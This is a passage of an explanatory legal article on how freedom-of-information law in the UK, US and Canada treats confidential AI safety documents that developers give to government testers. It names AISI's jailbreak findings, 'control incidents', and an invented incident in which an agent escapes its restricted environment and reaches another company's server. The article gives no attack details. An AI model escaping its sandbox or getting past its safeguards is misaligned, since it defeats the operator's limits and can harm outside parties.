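# Freedom-of-information law and the confidential safety information AI developers give to governments

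## Access law and the safety documents AI developers give to governments

Freedom-of-information laws, called public access laws here, give members of the public a right to obtain information that public bodies hold. Sweden adopted the first in 1766. The United States passed its Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in 1966, and the United Kingdom passed an act of the same name in 2000. These laws cover documents that public bodies receive as well as those they write. For example, members of the public can request the trial data that drug companies send to regulators and the prices that contractors disclose. Most public access laws therefore include an exemption (a ground on which the body may or must withhold information) for at least some of what outsiders supply in confidence.

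Since 2024, several developers of the most advanced AI models have let government testers in the United States and the United Kingdom examine models before release, and governments now also ask developers to report failures of their safety controls. Both activities produce documents that the developers usually expect to stay private. Legislators wrote most of the relevant exemptions in freedom-of-information law long before any government tested an AI model, and it is uncertain how well they fit these documents.

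### How an access request works

Anyone can make a request under the UK's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* or the US statute, since both give the right to "any person". Requesters need not be citizens or give a reason, so a journalist and a rival AI company have the same right to ask. Under the UK act, the authority must in general say whether it holds the information and, if it does, provide it. The first duty, called the "duty to confirm or deny", matters when the existence of a document would itself be news, as it might be with a report of a safety failure. US courts have accepted that an agency may sometimes refuse to say whether a record exists.

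The UK right of access covers information that an authority holds when the request arrives, including information that somebody else holds for it, but not information that the authority holds only on another person's behalf. The US right covers "agency records", which the Supreme Court has read as documents that an agency created or obtained and that it controlled at the time of the request. The format makes little difference to whether information is covered. In March 2025 a requester asked the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the prompts that four ministers had typed into ChatGPT and similar systems, and for the answers. DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held this material but refused to release it because the request was too burdensome, a ground unrelated to the sensitivity of the contents.

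If the body does hold the information, it then looks for an exemption. Exemptions apply to information and not to whole documents, so a body that can withhold two paragraphs of a report must usually release the rest, which is called partial release. They also differ in how much the body has to prove:

- A class exemption covers a type of information without any showing that release would do harm. Section 23 of the UK act, on information that comes from or concerns the security and intelligence bodies, is an example.
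- A harm test requires the body to show that disclosure is likely to cause a specified harm. Section 43(2) of the UK act exempts information whose release would, or would be likely to, prejudice somebody's commercial interests.
- A public interest override requires release of exempt information when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy. The UK's national security exemption, section 24, is subject to one.

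Under the UK act's public-interest override, an authority may withhold information only if the public interest in maintaining the exemption outweighs the public interest in disclosure, so it must release the information if the two are equal. The override does not apply to exemptions the act lists as "absolute", including section 41, which covers information provided in confidence. The US statute has no general override.

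In the UK, a requester who is refused information can usually ask for an internal review, then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), an independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal. The ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) is a typical case. The requester wanted information connected with the 2024 general election, and the department (DSIT) refused two parts of the request on national security grounds. DSIT released one of those parts during the Commissioner's investigation, although the Commissioner did not uphold the complaint about the exemption. In the US, the requester appeals within the agency and can then sue in federal court, where the judge considers the question afresh and the agency has to justify withholding the information.

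A supplier usually hears about a request before the information is released, but it cannot veto the release in either the US or the UK. A 1987 executive order requires US agencies to notify a company when they may have to disclose its confidential commercial information, and to let it object. If the agency still decides to release the information, it must explain why and give the company notice, which leaves time to ask a court to block the release. In the UK, a code of practice under section 45 of the Freedom of Information Act encourages authorities to consult people whose interests disclosure would affect.

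### The government testers: CAISI and AISI

The American testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, following a 2023 executive order. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements with developers, separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set up a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

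On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that all five major US laboratories were participating, a count that excludes Meta. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

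Under the agreements, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so the resulting records can describe how the models behave without their full safeguards. The agreements also allow for testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part in tests, so several agencies could hold records of the same test, and each might receive an access request.

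The public knows little about the terms. A week after the May announcement, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed details of the new agreements from its website and that the link now led to CAISI's site. According to TNW's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*, that site had general information about the program but not the specifics of the arrangement.

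CAISI has since changed its name again. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The center now appears on NIST's website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It made its agreements and published most of its work as CAISI.

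The UK counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023. It is much larger than CAISI. In May 2026, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI had about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, against about $10 million for CAISI that year. AISI was part of DSIT until July 2026, when the government broke up that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of the UK government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). Because AISI is part of a department and not a separate authority, requests for its records now go to the Cabinet Office.

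Neither CAISI nor AISI can compel a developer to hand over a model. Both rely on voluntary agreements, and CAISI had no permanent legal standing as of May 2026. Access can also be fragile for reasons unrelated to disclosure. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This followed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

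### The documents at stake

Much of the material comes from pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before release. Typical capability tests measure how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to make the model give that help after its developer has trained it to refuse.

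Developers run such tests themselves and can send the results to a government body. Sending a pre-release evaluation report to CAISI in the US or AISI in the UK is voluntary. The US also has a separate voluntary framework for assessing advanced models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that developers participating in this framework make certain models available to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them.

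CAISI and AISI also write their own reports on developers' models, and much of what they find goes back to the company. One AISI team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours of work. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that AISI shares such results and the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". A single weakness can therefore produce several records, including the finding, the company's reply and the result of a retest. Sometimes the public account comes from the company. In September 2025, NIST (2025) pointed readers to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements they had made after testing by CAISI and AISI.

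CAISI publishes some assessments, but these may not be representative of what it holds. Several on NIST's website cover models from Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, so CAISI did not need a confidential agreement with the developer to test them. The site also lists joint US–UK tests from late 2024 of American models that had not yet been deployed. Most of the 40 or more evaluations that CAISI counted by May 2026 do not seem to have a public report.

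Requesters can also seek the testing agreements. These are voluntary contracts or memoranda that a government body signs, and they may contain confidentiality terms that help show what each side expected to happen to the information.

Some incident notifications, in which a developer tells a public body about a safety failure, are voluntary, and others are required by law. On 16 October 2026 CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten recommended practices for incidents during training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the central idea is the "control incident", in which one or more AI agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed and that compromise the limits the operator has set. The agencies ask developers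 to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA, and to tell the public where appropriate. They also remind developers of existing legal duties, such as reporting certain cybersecurity incidents to CISA. Laws in California and New York require large developers to report serious safety incidents to state authorities, with New York's taking effect in 2027. The EU's AI Act requires similar reports from providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

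Summaries of risk from internal use are the least familiar of these documents. Developers often use a new model inside the company, for example to write code, months before customers see it, and a model that misbehaves there could do damage even if it is never sold. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. CAISI's and AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so any similar account they receive is too.

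### What developers already publish

Developers disclose a good deal of safety information on their own, mainly in system cards, which are documents, sometimes more than a hundred pages long, that companies publish when they release a model. A system card usually reports scores on tests for dangerous capabilities, describes the safeguards and how well they worked, and gives examples of bad behavior observed in testing. Some also summarize what outside testers, including CAISI and AISI, looked at.

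The cards also leave things out. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card of March 2023 showed harmful answers from an early version of the model next to the released version's answers. But OpenAI left details of the model's size, training data and computing power out of the accompanying technical report, citing both competition and safety. Cards also tend to describe weaknesses in general terms, without the exact method a reader would need to repeat an attack. A card normally appears at release, so a model that the company is still testing or has shelved may not have one.

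A requester can therefore often find a public version of some of the information a government body holds, at least for released models. The public and government versions overlap more for some kinds of information than for others, even within a single report.

### A sample file

An invented example illustrates those differences. A developer has given a government testing body, which could be CAISI or AISI, early access to an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement. Both sides expect the exchange to stay private. The file contains the testers' five-part report, (A) to (E), and a one-page incident notification, (F). A journalist requests the whole file before the model is released.

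| Part | Contents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Capability scores | The model completed 71 of 90 hacking tasks; biology and chemistry scores follow. The developer's own scores appear alongside. | The testers ran the tests; the developer supplied its own scores |
| (B) Test questions and methods | The questions themselves, the scoring rules and the tools the model could use | The testers' own work, apart from one set of questions that the developer lent |
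| (C) Weaknesses found in safeguards | Two step-by-step methods for getting past the model's refusals. The developer has fixed one; the other still works. | The testers discovered both |
| (D) Technical details of the model | Its architecture, the computing power used in training and the design of its safety filters | The developer supplied these in writing |
| (E) The evaluators' conclusions | A judgment that the model would give real help to a skilled attacker, and advice to fix the second weakness before release | The testers wrote this |
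| (F) Incident notification | During an internal test an agent left its restricted environment and reached another company's server. Staff stopped it within three hours. The page names the other company. | The developer wrote it and sent it voluntarily |

Testers have a practical reason to guard the questions in part (B), whoever wrote them. AI models can learn the answers to a widely circulated test, and a high score then means little. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISI, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the test's developers had to make sure models had never seen the questions before.

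## Who supplied the information, and was it given in confidence?

Exemptions for information given in confidence usually apply only if an outside supplier, here the AI developer, provided the information and did so in confidence. Information that the public body created itself normally falls outside the exemption, even if it is very sensitive. This seriously limits the exemption's use for AI testing, because the testers write much of a typical evaluation report.

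Canada's Access to Information Act exempts confidential information "supplied" to the government by a third party, while section 41 of the UK act exempts information "obtained" from another person. The US exemption for confidential business information also uses "obtained", though US courts have their own test for "confidential". A public body that cannot meet these conditions can try another exemption, such as the UK's for commercial interests, but it would have to show harm from disclosure.

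### Inspection reports

Canadian courts have worked out much of what "supplied" means through disputes about inspections, in which an official examines a company's premises or product and records the findings. These cases are a useful comparison for AI testing, although they do not bind UK or US courts.

The leading case is the Federal Court of Appeal's *Canada Packers Inc. v. Canada (Minister of Agriculture)* (1988). A newspaper reporter and a consumer researcher had each requested government audits of meat-packing plants around Kitchener, Ontario. The agriculture minister first planned to release the audits with heavy deletions, but after Canada's Information Commissioner recommended disclosure, he decided to remove only the number of employees and the number of animals killed. Canada Packers went to court to stop the release, arguing among other things that the audits listed a plant's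 faults and left out anything satisfactory.

The company lost. The court held that the company had supplied only the kill counts and employee numbers, which the minister was already withholding. The rest consisted of "judgments made by government inspectors on what they have themselves observed". Those observations were not the company's information, even though they were about its own plants.

A year later, the Federal Court applied the same reasoning to airline safety in *Air Atonabee Ltd. v. Canada (Minister of Transport)*. It held that inspectors' comments were the government's own information, even when based on records the airline kept partly for inspection. The court also held that information is confidential under Canadian law only if the public cannot get it elsewhere or by its own observation, the supplier reasonably expected it to be kept confidential, and confidentiality supports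 a relationship with the government that benefits the public.

In *Merck Frosst Canada Ltd. v. Canada (Health)* (2012), a dispute over Health Canada's records on an asthma drug, the Supreme Court of Canada clarified how the supply condition applies to documents that mix a company's information with officials' work. The court held that the condition depends on the content of the information, not on whose document contains it. Information a company supplied stays protected when an official copies it into a government memo, and passages that would reveal it are protected too. Conclusions that officials reach from their own observations generally do not count as supplied.

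These rulings suggest that, in an AI evaluation, a tester's scores and judgments count as the government's own information, while the developer's technical details do not. Canada also has a rule that usually prevents the government from using its business-information exemption to withhold the results of its own product tests.

### What counts as "obtained" in the UK

The UK has reached similar answers, with some exceptions that could help AI developers. The ICO's *How do you apply section 41?* says that information an authority produces itself is not usually "obtained" from anybody. For example, a UK department sent information about itself to the charity Stonewall, which rated the department as an employer. The Information Commissioner decided that the department had obtained Stonewall's rating from another person, but not its own submission.

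An authority's own record can contain information obtained from someone else. The tribunal accepted that section 41 could cover the parts of a business department note that recorded what the Confederation of British Industry, a lobby group, had told ministers in meetings. Otherwise an informant's letter to the police would qualify, but an officer's note of the informant saying the same thing would not. A supplier's identity can also qualify. In 2014 the Court of Appeal held that the names of companies applying for licences to export to Iran were obtained from them through their applications, however the department processed them.

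If a document mixes information the authority obtained with information it created, the authority should separate them. In a case about an NHS England report that analyzed data from hospitals and other health bodies, the Commissioner decided that section 41 could cover the data but not the conclusions, which were NHS England's own recommendations and did not refer to individual hospital trusts. But if an authority's comments are so specific that they would reveal what somebody told it in confidence, the ICO advises treating the whole passage as obtained. Its examples, which are mostly medical, include a doctor's notes of a patient's symptoms and a hospital's x-rays of a patient.

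### The rest of the section 41 test

Once an authority shows that it obtained the information, it must also show that releasing it would be an "actionable" breach of confidence, meaning one for which somebody could sue and win. The authority assesses this as if it were releasing the information outside the act. The legal test has three elements and comes from the ordinary law of confidence, mainly *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd*, a High Court case reported in 1969 about the design of a moped engine.

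1. **The information must have the "necessary quality of confidence".** It must be more than trivial, and the public must not already have access to it. Sharing it with a limited group on confidential terms does not end its protection, so a developer would not lose protection merely because testers from several agencies saw its documents. ICO considers that commercial information permanently loses its confidentiality once it has entered the public domain. That applies to what the developer published, and further unpublished detail on the same subject can remain confidential.

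2. **The supplier must have communicated it in circumstances that create an obligation of confidence.** The supplier can ask for confidentiality expressly, or the circumstances can imply it. The judge in *Coco* asked whether a reasonable person receiving the information would have realized that it was confidential. He added that a recipient would find it hard to deny this where somebody provided commercially valuable information in a business-like way for a shared purpose. Voluntary safety testing fits that description well.

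3. **Release must be an unauthorized use of the information.** Where the information is commercial, the authority must also show that release would be to the supplier's detriment. A tribunal insisted on this in 2010, in a case about universities that had voluntarily given a funding body information on the state of their buildings. It also required the authority to show that a claim would more likely than not succeed, and not merely that somebody could argue it.

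The ICO's *What else do you need to consider?* explains that if whoever could sue waives the right to do so, there is no actionable breach and section 41 no longer applies. A developer that is content for AISI to release a finding can therefore remove this obstacle by agreeing to its release.

A claim also fails if the public interest justifies the breach. This defence means that the public interest is still weighed under section 41, even though the act's own override does not apply there. Unlike the override, the defence starts from the position that the confidence stands unless something outweighs it. *Derry City Council v The Information Commissioner* (2006) records a dispute over how much this difference matters. The council's barrister argued that the balance starts in favour of confidentiality, and that judges had developed the defence for crime and other wrongdoing. The Commissioner's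 barrister argued for a balance much like the one in the act. The ICO now advises that the defence and the override involve different tests.

The same decision refers to cases in which courts blocked public release but allowed disclosure to the appropriate regulator. A developer could cite these cases to argue that the government testers already have the information and can act on it. The requester would answer that neither CAISI nor AISI has a regulator's powers over the developer, so telling them about a danger does not guarantee that anyone will fix it.

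Section 41 also lets an authority refuse to say whether it holds information, if answering yes or no would itself be an actionable breach of confidence. The authority does not have to show that it obtained anything, since naming a source would give away the answer. The ICO expects this to arise mainly with very specific requests. A request for the number of models AISI tested last year should get a normal answer, but a request about tests of one named company's unannounced model might not.

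### Why a confidentiality clause is not enough

A confidentiality clause in a testing agreement is useful evidence of whether information was given in confidence, but a public body cannot use a contract to remove the public's statutory right of access. The information must still meet the terms of an exemption to be withheld.

*Derry City Council v The Information Commissioner* is the clearest example. In 1999 Ryanair sent the council, which owned an airport, a fax marked "private and confidential" with the terms on which the airline would fly from there. In 2005 a Belfast Telegraph journalist asked how much Ryanair paid. The tribunal decided that the terms of a concluded contract are not "obtained" by one party from the other. It treated the fax the same way because the two sides had operated on its terms without ever signing a formal contract.

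The tribunal accepted that the council owed Ryanair an obligation of confidence, since airlines reasonably expect such terms to stay private. That obligation would have lasted until the terms became public or stopped mattering commercially. But the exemption failed because the council had not obtained the information from Ryanair. The tribunal recognized that an entire government contract might therefore be open to the public, however clear its confidentiality terms, unless another exemption applied. The council also relied on the commercial interests exemption, but the tribunal found that the public interest favored disclosure.

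The same reasoning would apply to the testing agreements that AISI signs. A requester could probably defeat a section 41 claim over their main terms, such as how long testers get access or who may publish the results. Section 41 could still cover technical material in a schedule, because the tribunal did not rule out that a contract may contain information one party had actually obtained from the other. The ICO gives a detailed description of a contractor's industrial process as an example. Each side's negotiating position before the agreement could also qualify.

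A confidentiality clause can also cover more than the exemption does. If AISI promised not to publish its own findings without the developer's consent and then published them anyway, the developer might be able to sue for breach of contract. But section 41 covers information only if AISI obtained it from somebody else and disclosing it would be an actionable breach of confidence, so it does not cover findings that AISI produced itself.

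A confidentiality label carries even less weight. The government's drug advisers sent the Home Office a report marked "confidential", but in 2023 a tribunal rejected the department's section 41 claim because the advisers' terms of work with it assumed openness and nobody had explained the marking.

### The Home Office's AI pilot evaluation

The Information Commissioner has upheld the use of section 41 in a case about an AI evaluation, although not one of a developer's unreleased model. The Home Office had piloted two tools for officials who decide asylum claims. According to its public summary of the evaluation, *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), one tool summarized interview transcripts and the other found and summarized information about policy on particular countries.

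The Home Office refused a request for information about the evaluation of AI pilots in asylum processing, citing section 41 and the exemptions for the formulation of government policy and for personal information. On 8 June 2026, the Commissioner decided that the department could rely on section 41 and the policy exemption (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

The published summary of the decision does not identify the supplier or explain why the information was treated as confidential. Since section 41 covers only information from outside the authority, the Commissioner must have accepted that some of the material came from outside the Home Office. A company that built one of the tools is an obvious candidate, but that is a guess. The decision shows that information in a government AI evaluation can meet the section 41 test. It gives little indication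 of how much of an AISI report would, particularly as the Commissioner also accepted the policy exemption, which applies whether or not the information came from outside the authority.

### Three hard cases

When AISI writes a report from its own tests, the results look like the inspectors' judgments in *Canada Packers*, because AISI produces them. Unlike the inspectors, AISI has no power to inspect and depends on the developer's permission. But the Canadian court's reasoning depended on who made the observations, not on whether the company could refuse to admit the inspectors.

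The developer's best reply is probably to compare test results to an x-ray. The hospital creates the image, yet the ICO treats it as obtained from the patient, and a developer could argue that its unreleased model is in the patient's position. The comparison seems weak for most test results, because AISI can usually report a score without repeating anything the developer told it, whereas a doctor's notes are hard to separate from what the patient disclosed. The developer has a better argument where a result is closely connected to what it disclosed, for example where AISI's description of how it attacked a safety filter reveals a design the developer had explained in confidence.

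The developer may get a chance to check a draft of the report for mistakes. If it corrects the figure for how much computing power the model used, the new figure is information obtained from the developer. So is an email disputing a finding, or AISI's note of a call about it. But a conclusion that AISI rewords after hearing the developer's objections is still AISI's conclusion.

Heavy editing by both sides may even weaken the developer's position. In 2008 the Department of Health argued that it had obtained a contract from a supplier because the supplier had done most of the drafting. The tribunal rejected this because the department had made substantive suggestions and the two sides had agreed the terms together. A tribunal could reach the same conclusion about a report that a developer had negotiated line by line. Drafts need separate care, because anyone with both versions of the report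 could compare them and work out what the developer had said.

When a government summary quotes a developer's figure, the developer is still the source. In *Canada Packers*, kill counts that appeared in the government's own reports still counted as supplied. It is less clear how far this extends to statements based on the figure. If AISI releases its own score of 71 out of 90 and adds that the developer's result was within one point, it has nearly disclosed the developer's score. A statement that several developers' scores rose over a year would probably reveal nothing about any one of them.

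### The sample file

The table applies the two conditions to parts (A) to (E) under UK law, assuming that the agreement includes a confidentiality clause and that the developer has published none of the information.

| Part | Obtained from the developer? | Given in confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Capability scores | The developer's own scores, yes; the testers' scores, no | Probably, for the developer's scores |
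| (B) Test questions and methods | Only the set of questions that the developer lent | Probably, for the lent questions |
| (C) Weaknesses found in safeguards | Probably not, except for details that reveal what the developer told the testers | Only for those details |
| (D) Technical details of the model | Yes | Very likely |
| (E) The evaluators' conclusions | No, unless they repeat the developer's information | Only for anything repeated |

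The developer has the strongest claim to confidentiality over part (D). The developer wrote it, competitors would like to have it, and disclosing it to them would clearly be detrimental to the developer. Whether the developer's scores in part (A) are confidential depends more on timing. An authority has to judge whether information is public no later than the statutory deadline for its reply, normally 20 working days after the request. If the developer releases the model in that time and publishes the scores in its system card, they are no longer confidential.

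Part (C), probably the most dangerous page in the file, contains a working method for getting past the model's refusals. Section 41 protects this method less than it protects the developer's own test scores, because the testers discovered it rather than receiving it from the developer. To withhold it, the government would generally have to use an exemption based on the harm release would cause, or one for national security.

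## The United States test for confidential business information

FOIA has no general exemption for information that a company gave the government in confidence. The closest equivalent to section 41 of the UK act is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and some other business information. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reads "trade secrets" narrowly, as secret formulas, processes and similar things that a firm uses to make its products. Most of a developer's safety documents would therefore have to qualify as other business information. For that, the agency must show that the information is commercial or financial, that it came from a person, and that it is "privileged or confidential". ("Privileged" refers to protections like the one for legal advice and rarely matters for safety documents.)

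"Person" includes companies and most other organizations, but not federal agencies. CAISI's own findings therefore face much the same obstacle as AISI's. However, US courts let an agency withhold parts of its own documents that would reveal what a company told it.

Agencies usually try to justify withholding records with sworn statements from officials. Anyone can sue in Washington, so the D.C. Circuit has decided many of the leading cases. Requesters can also sue where they live or work, or where the agency keeps the records. The choice of court can matter because judges outside Washington need not follow the D.C. Circuit.

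### What makes information confidential

Congress did not define "confidential" in FOIA, and for decades most federal courts decided whether information was confidential by considering what harm its release would cause. Under the test from *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*, a 1974 D.C. Circuit decision, information was confidential only if its release was likely to impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in the future or to cause substantial harm to the supplier's competitive position. Proving competitive harm could take years. In *National Parks* itself, the trial court held days of hearings after the first appeal, and after a second appeal the D.C. Circuit sent the case back again for more evidence about the competition that two park concession companies faced.

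In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit limited the *National Parks* test to information that companies had to provide. The requester wanted safety reports that a consortium of nuclear utilities had prepared and voluntarily shared with the regulator. For voluntary information, the court asked only whether the supplier would customarily release that kind of information to the public. CAISI's position is similar to the regulator's because AI developers voluntarily give it candid safety information about a hazardous technology.

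The Supreme Court ended the competitive-harm requirement for all suppliers in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture for each store's annual food-stamp payments from 2005 to 2010. The trial judge found that release could do the stores some competitive harm but not substantial harm, and ordered disclosure. The department did not appeal, but it alerted the retailers, and their trade association took over the case and won.

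Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six justices, relied on what "confidential" ordinarily meant when Congress passed FOIA in 1966. Dictionaries from the period suggested two possible conditions: that the owner customarily keeps the information private, and that the recipient gives some assurance of secrecy. None of them mentioned competitive harm. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It also saw no persuasive reason to define the word differently for voluntary and compulsory submissions.

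The owner must have kept the information private, but the Court did not decide whether the government must also have promised to do so. The government had long promised privacy to food-stamp retailers, so the answer made no difference in that case, but it could matter for AI documents. A developer that lets CAISI test a model under a signed agreement has probably received some assurance of privacy, while a developer that emails an official about an unexpected safety problem may have none. Justice Department guidance from 2019 advises agencies that private information can stay confidential without a promise, unless the government had indicated that it would disclose the information, but courts do not have to accept that view.

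Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, agreed that the old test demanded too much but would still have required that release cause "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests. He would have counted harm that does not come from competitors, such as customers abandoning a product, but not mere embarrassment. Without a harm requirement, he argued, FOIA would be useless for examining dealings between government and business whenever both preferred secrecy. The majority answered that neither side had asked for this reading, and that assurances of privacy may encourage companies to cooperate with federal programs. Both arguments apply to a testing agreement between CAISI and a developer, because it depends on the company's cooperation and both parties may prefer that the results stay private.

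### Whether safety findings are commercial

Information that meets the *Argus Leader* test is exempt only if it is also commercial or financial. Judge Cornelia Pillard of the D.C. Circuit explained the limits of "commercial" in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023). The Bureau of Prisons had refused to name the companies that supplied and tested pentobarbital, the drug it used to execute 13 people between July 2020 and January 2021. It argued that the names were commercial because disclosing them would expose the companies to protests and lost business.

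The court rejected this argument and held that information must be commercial "in and of itself", meaning that it relates to the exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit. Commercial consequences are not enough. If they were, Pillard wrote, an agency and a contractor could agree to keep information from the public whenever publicity might hurt the contractor's business. The court sent the case back without deciding whether a company's name could ever be commercial. Judge David Sentelle agreed with the result but said that the suppliers "quite reasonably" wanted to stay anonymous (Seiden 2023, *Shielding Lethal Injection Contractors' Identities Not Justified*, Bloomberg Law).

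An AI developer may want to keep a bad test result private mainly to avoid criticism. Under *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington*, that wish does not make the result commercial. But the same court has long treated safety data about a company's products as commercial for other reasons. In 1983 it held that safety data on medical devices were commercial because they documented how the manufacturers' products performed and would help win approval to sell them. In 1987, at an earlier stage of *Critical Mass*, it reached the same conclusion about the nuclear reports, which described how the plants operated, the health and safety problems that arose there, and how well some vendors' products worked.

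No US regulator has to approve a new AI model before its sale, so a court could not apply all of the reasoning about medical devices. Still, Pillard described the category as including reports on a product's "favorable or unfavorable attributes", which seems to cover a developer's test of how well its model can hack into computers. The developer's case is weaker for a model it never intends to sell. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit decided that a scientist's research designs in a grant application were not commercial, because the scientist was not engaged in trade. A company researching a future product is in a different position, but information about a purely experimental model might have only a distant connection to anything the company sells.

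The most recent appeals court decision on this point, *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (Johnstone, 2025), defined "commercial" more fully. The Center had asked for reports in which federal contractors listed their employees by job category, race, ethnicity and sex. The Labor Department withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 contractors that had objected to release. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that information is commercial if it was made to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit.

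The contractors' reports met neither condition. The department argued that headcounts reveal what a firm can produce. Allied Universal, for example, sells hours of security-guard work, so the number of its guards affects how many hours it can sell. The court replied that sales also depend on schedules, wages and other factors missing from the reports, so the headcounts had only an indirect connection to commerce. The ruling became final on 29 December 2025 after the government declined to seek reconsideration. The two sides still had other issues to settle before the trial court, according to Jackson Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Decision On EEO-1 Reports Is In, But The Case* (2026).

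Judge Anthony Johnstone's examples of commercial information included documentation of products' health and safety records, which supports treating an AI model's test results as commercial. But an AI developer's account of how many people work on safety, or of their backgrounds, looks more like the workforce reports and might not qualify. Johnstone also rejected the trial judge's view that commercial information must have commercial value, so a requester cannot defeat this part of the exemption merely by showing that a rival would have no use for a test score.

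### The foreseeable harm standard

A 2016 amendment to FOIA may have preserved part of the harm requirement that the Supreme Court later removed from the meaning of "confidential". For requests made after 30 June 2016, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if law prohibits disclosure. Congress was concerned that agencies were using exemptions even where release would do no harm. The wording comes from Attorney General Eric Holder's 2009 instructions to agencies. In 2022 Attorney General Merrick Garland told agencies to address the standard in their final letters to requesters, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Foreseeable Harm Standard*.

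*Argus Leader* did not involve this standard, because the newspaper made its request before the standard applied. Trial courts later disagreed about what interest Exemption 4 protects. In 2019 a federal court in Washington held that an agency must show that disclosure would genuinely harm the supplier's economic or business interests and so dissuade others from submitting similar information. The same year, a federal court in northern California held that the protected interest is the privacy of the information. On that reading, disclosure always harms the protected interest, because information stops being private once the government releases it.

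The first appeals court to consider the dispute rejected the Californian approach. Charles Seife, a science writer and journalism professor, had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for documents about Exondys 51, a drug for a fatal muscle disease. FDA reviewers had unanimously recommended against approving it because of weaknesses in the clinical studies, but the head of the agency's drug center overruled them. The FDA gave Seife more than 45,000 pages but redacted parts of the study reports that the manufacturer, Sarepta, had submitted. On appeal Seife accepted that the redacted information fell within Exemption 4, so the main issue was foreseeable harm.

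In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that the protected interests are the supplier's commercial or financial interests. Judge Denny Chin reasoned that Exemption 4 protects confidential information only if it is commercial or financial and came from a person, so the harm that matters is commercial or financial harm to that person. He added that the foreseeable harm standard applies to Exemption 4, although Congress excluded Exemption 3, which covers information that other statutes keep secret. If loss of privacy always counted as harm, the standard would add nothing in Exemption 4 cases.

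This last point seems to be the strongest argument in the dispute, because its opponents have to explain why Congress would impose a separate requirement that every agency automatically meets. The government's main answer was that the Supreme Court had identified confidentiality as the interest the exemption protects in *Argus Leader*. Chin replied that the Court had interpreted a single word and had never mentioned the 2016 law.

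The court accepted Seife's legal argument but ruled against him. It refused to make the agency measure how much value the information would lose. It accepted a Sarepta executive's statements that competitors could use the information to design studies of similar drugs and to predict the company's research. One of Seife's experts had written that the results had a "small incremental value to competitors", and the court took this as support for the company. The judges called the conflict within the FDA over the drug "concerning", but held that FOIA has no exception for cases where disclosure would benefit public health.

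The harm requirement therefore applies again in the Second Circuit, but in a much weaker form than in *National Parks*. SMU's *First Amendment Clinics Win Battle Over 2016 FOIA Amendments Meaning* reported that Seife's lawyers still called the ruling a significant win for requesters. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of "Competitive Harm"* (2022) summarized the ruling as requiring competitive harm, though not substantial harm. But Chin referred to commercial or financial harm of any kind, so the holding is wider than that. A developer might rely on losing a customer worried by the disclosure, even if no competitor learned anything useful.

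Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, information is not commercial merely because its release could cause bad publicity and lose a company business. But if the information is already commercial because it describes a product, the same loss may help the agency show foreseeable harm.

### Suppliers' objections and the Trade Secrets Act

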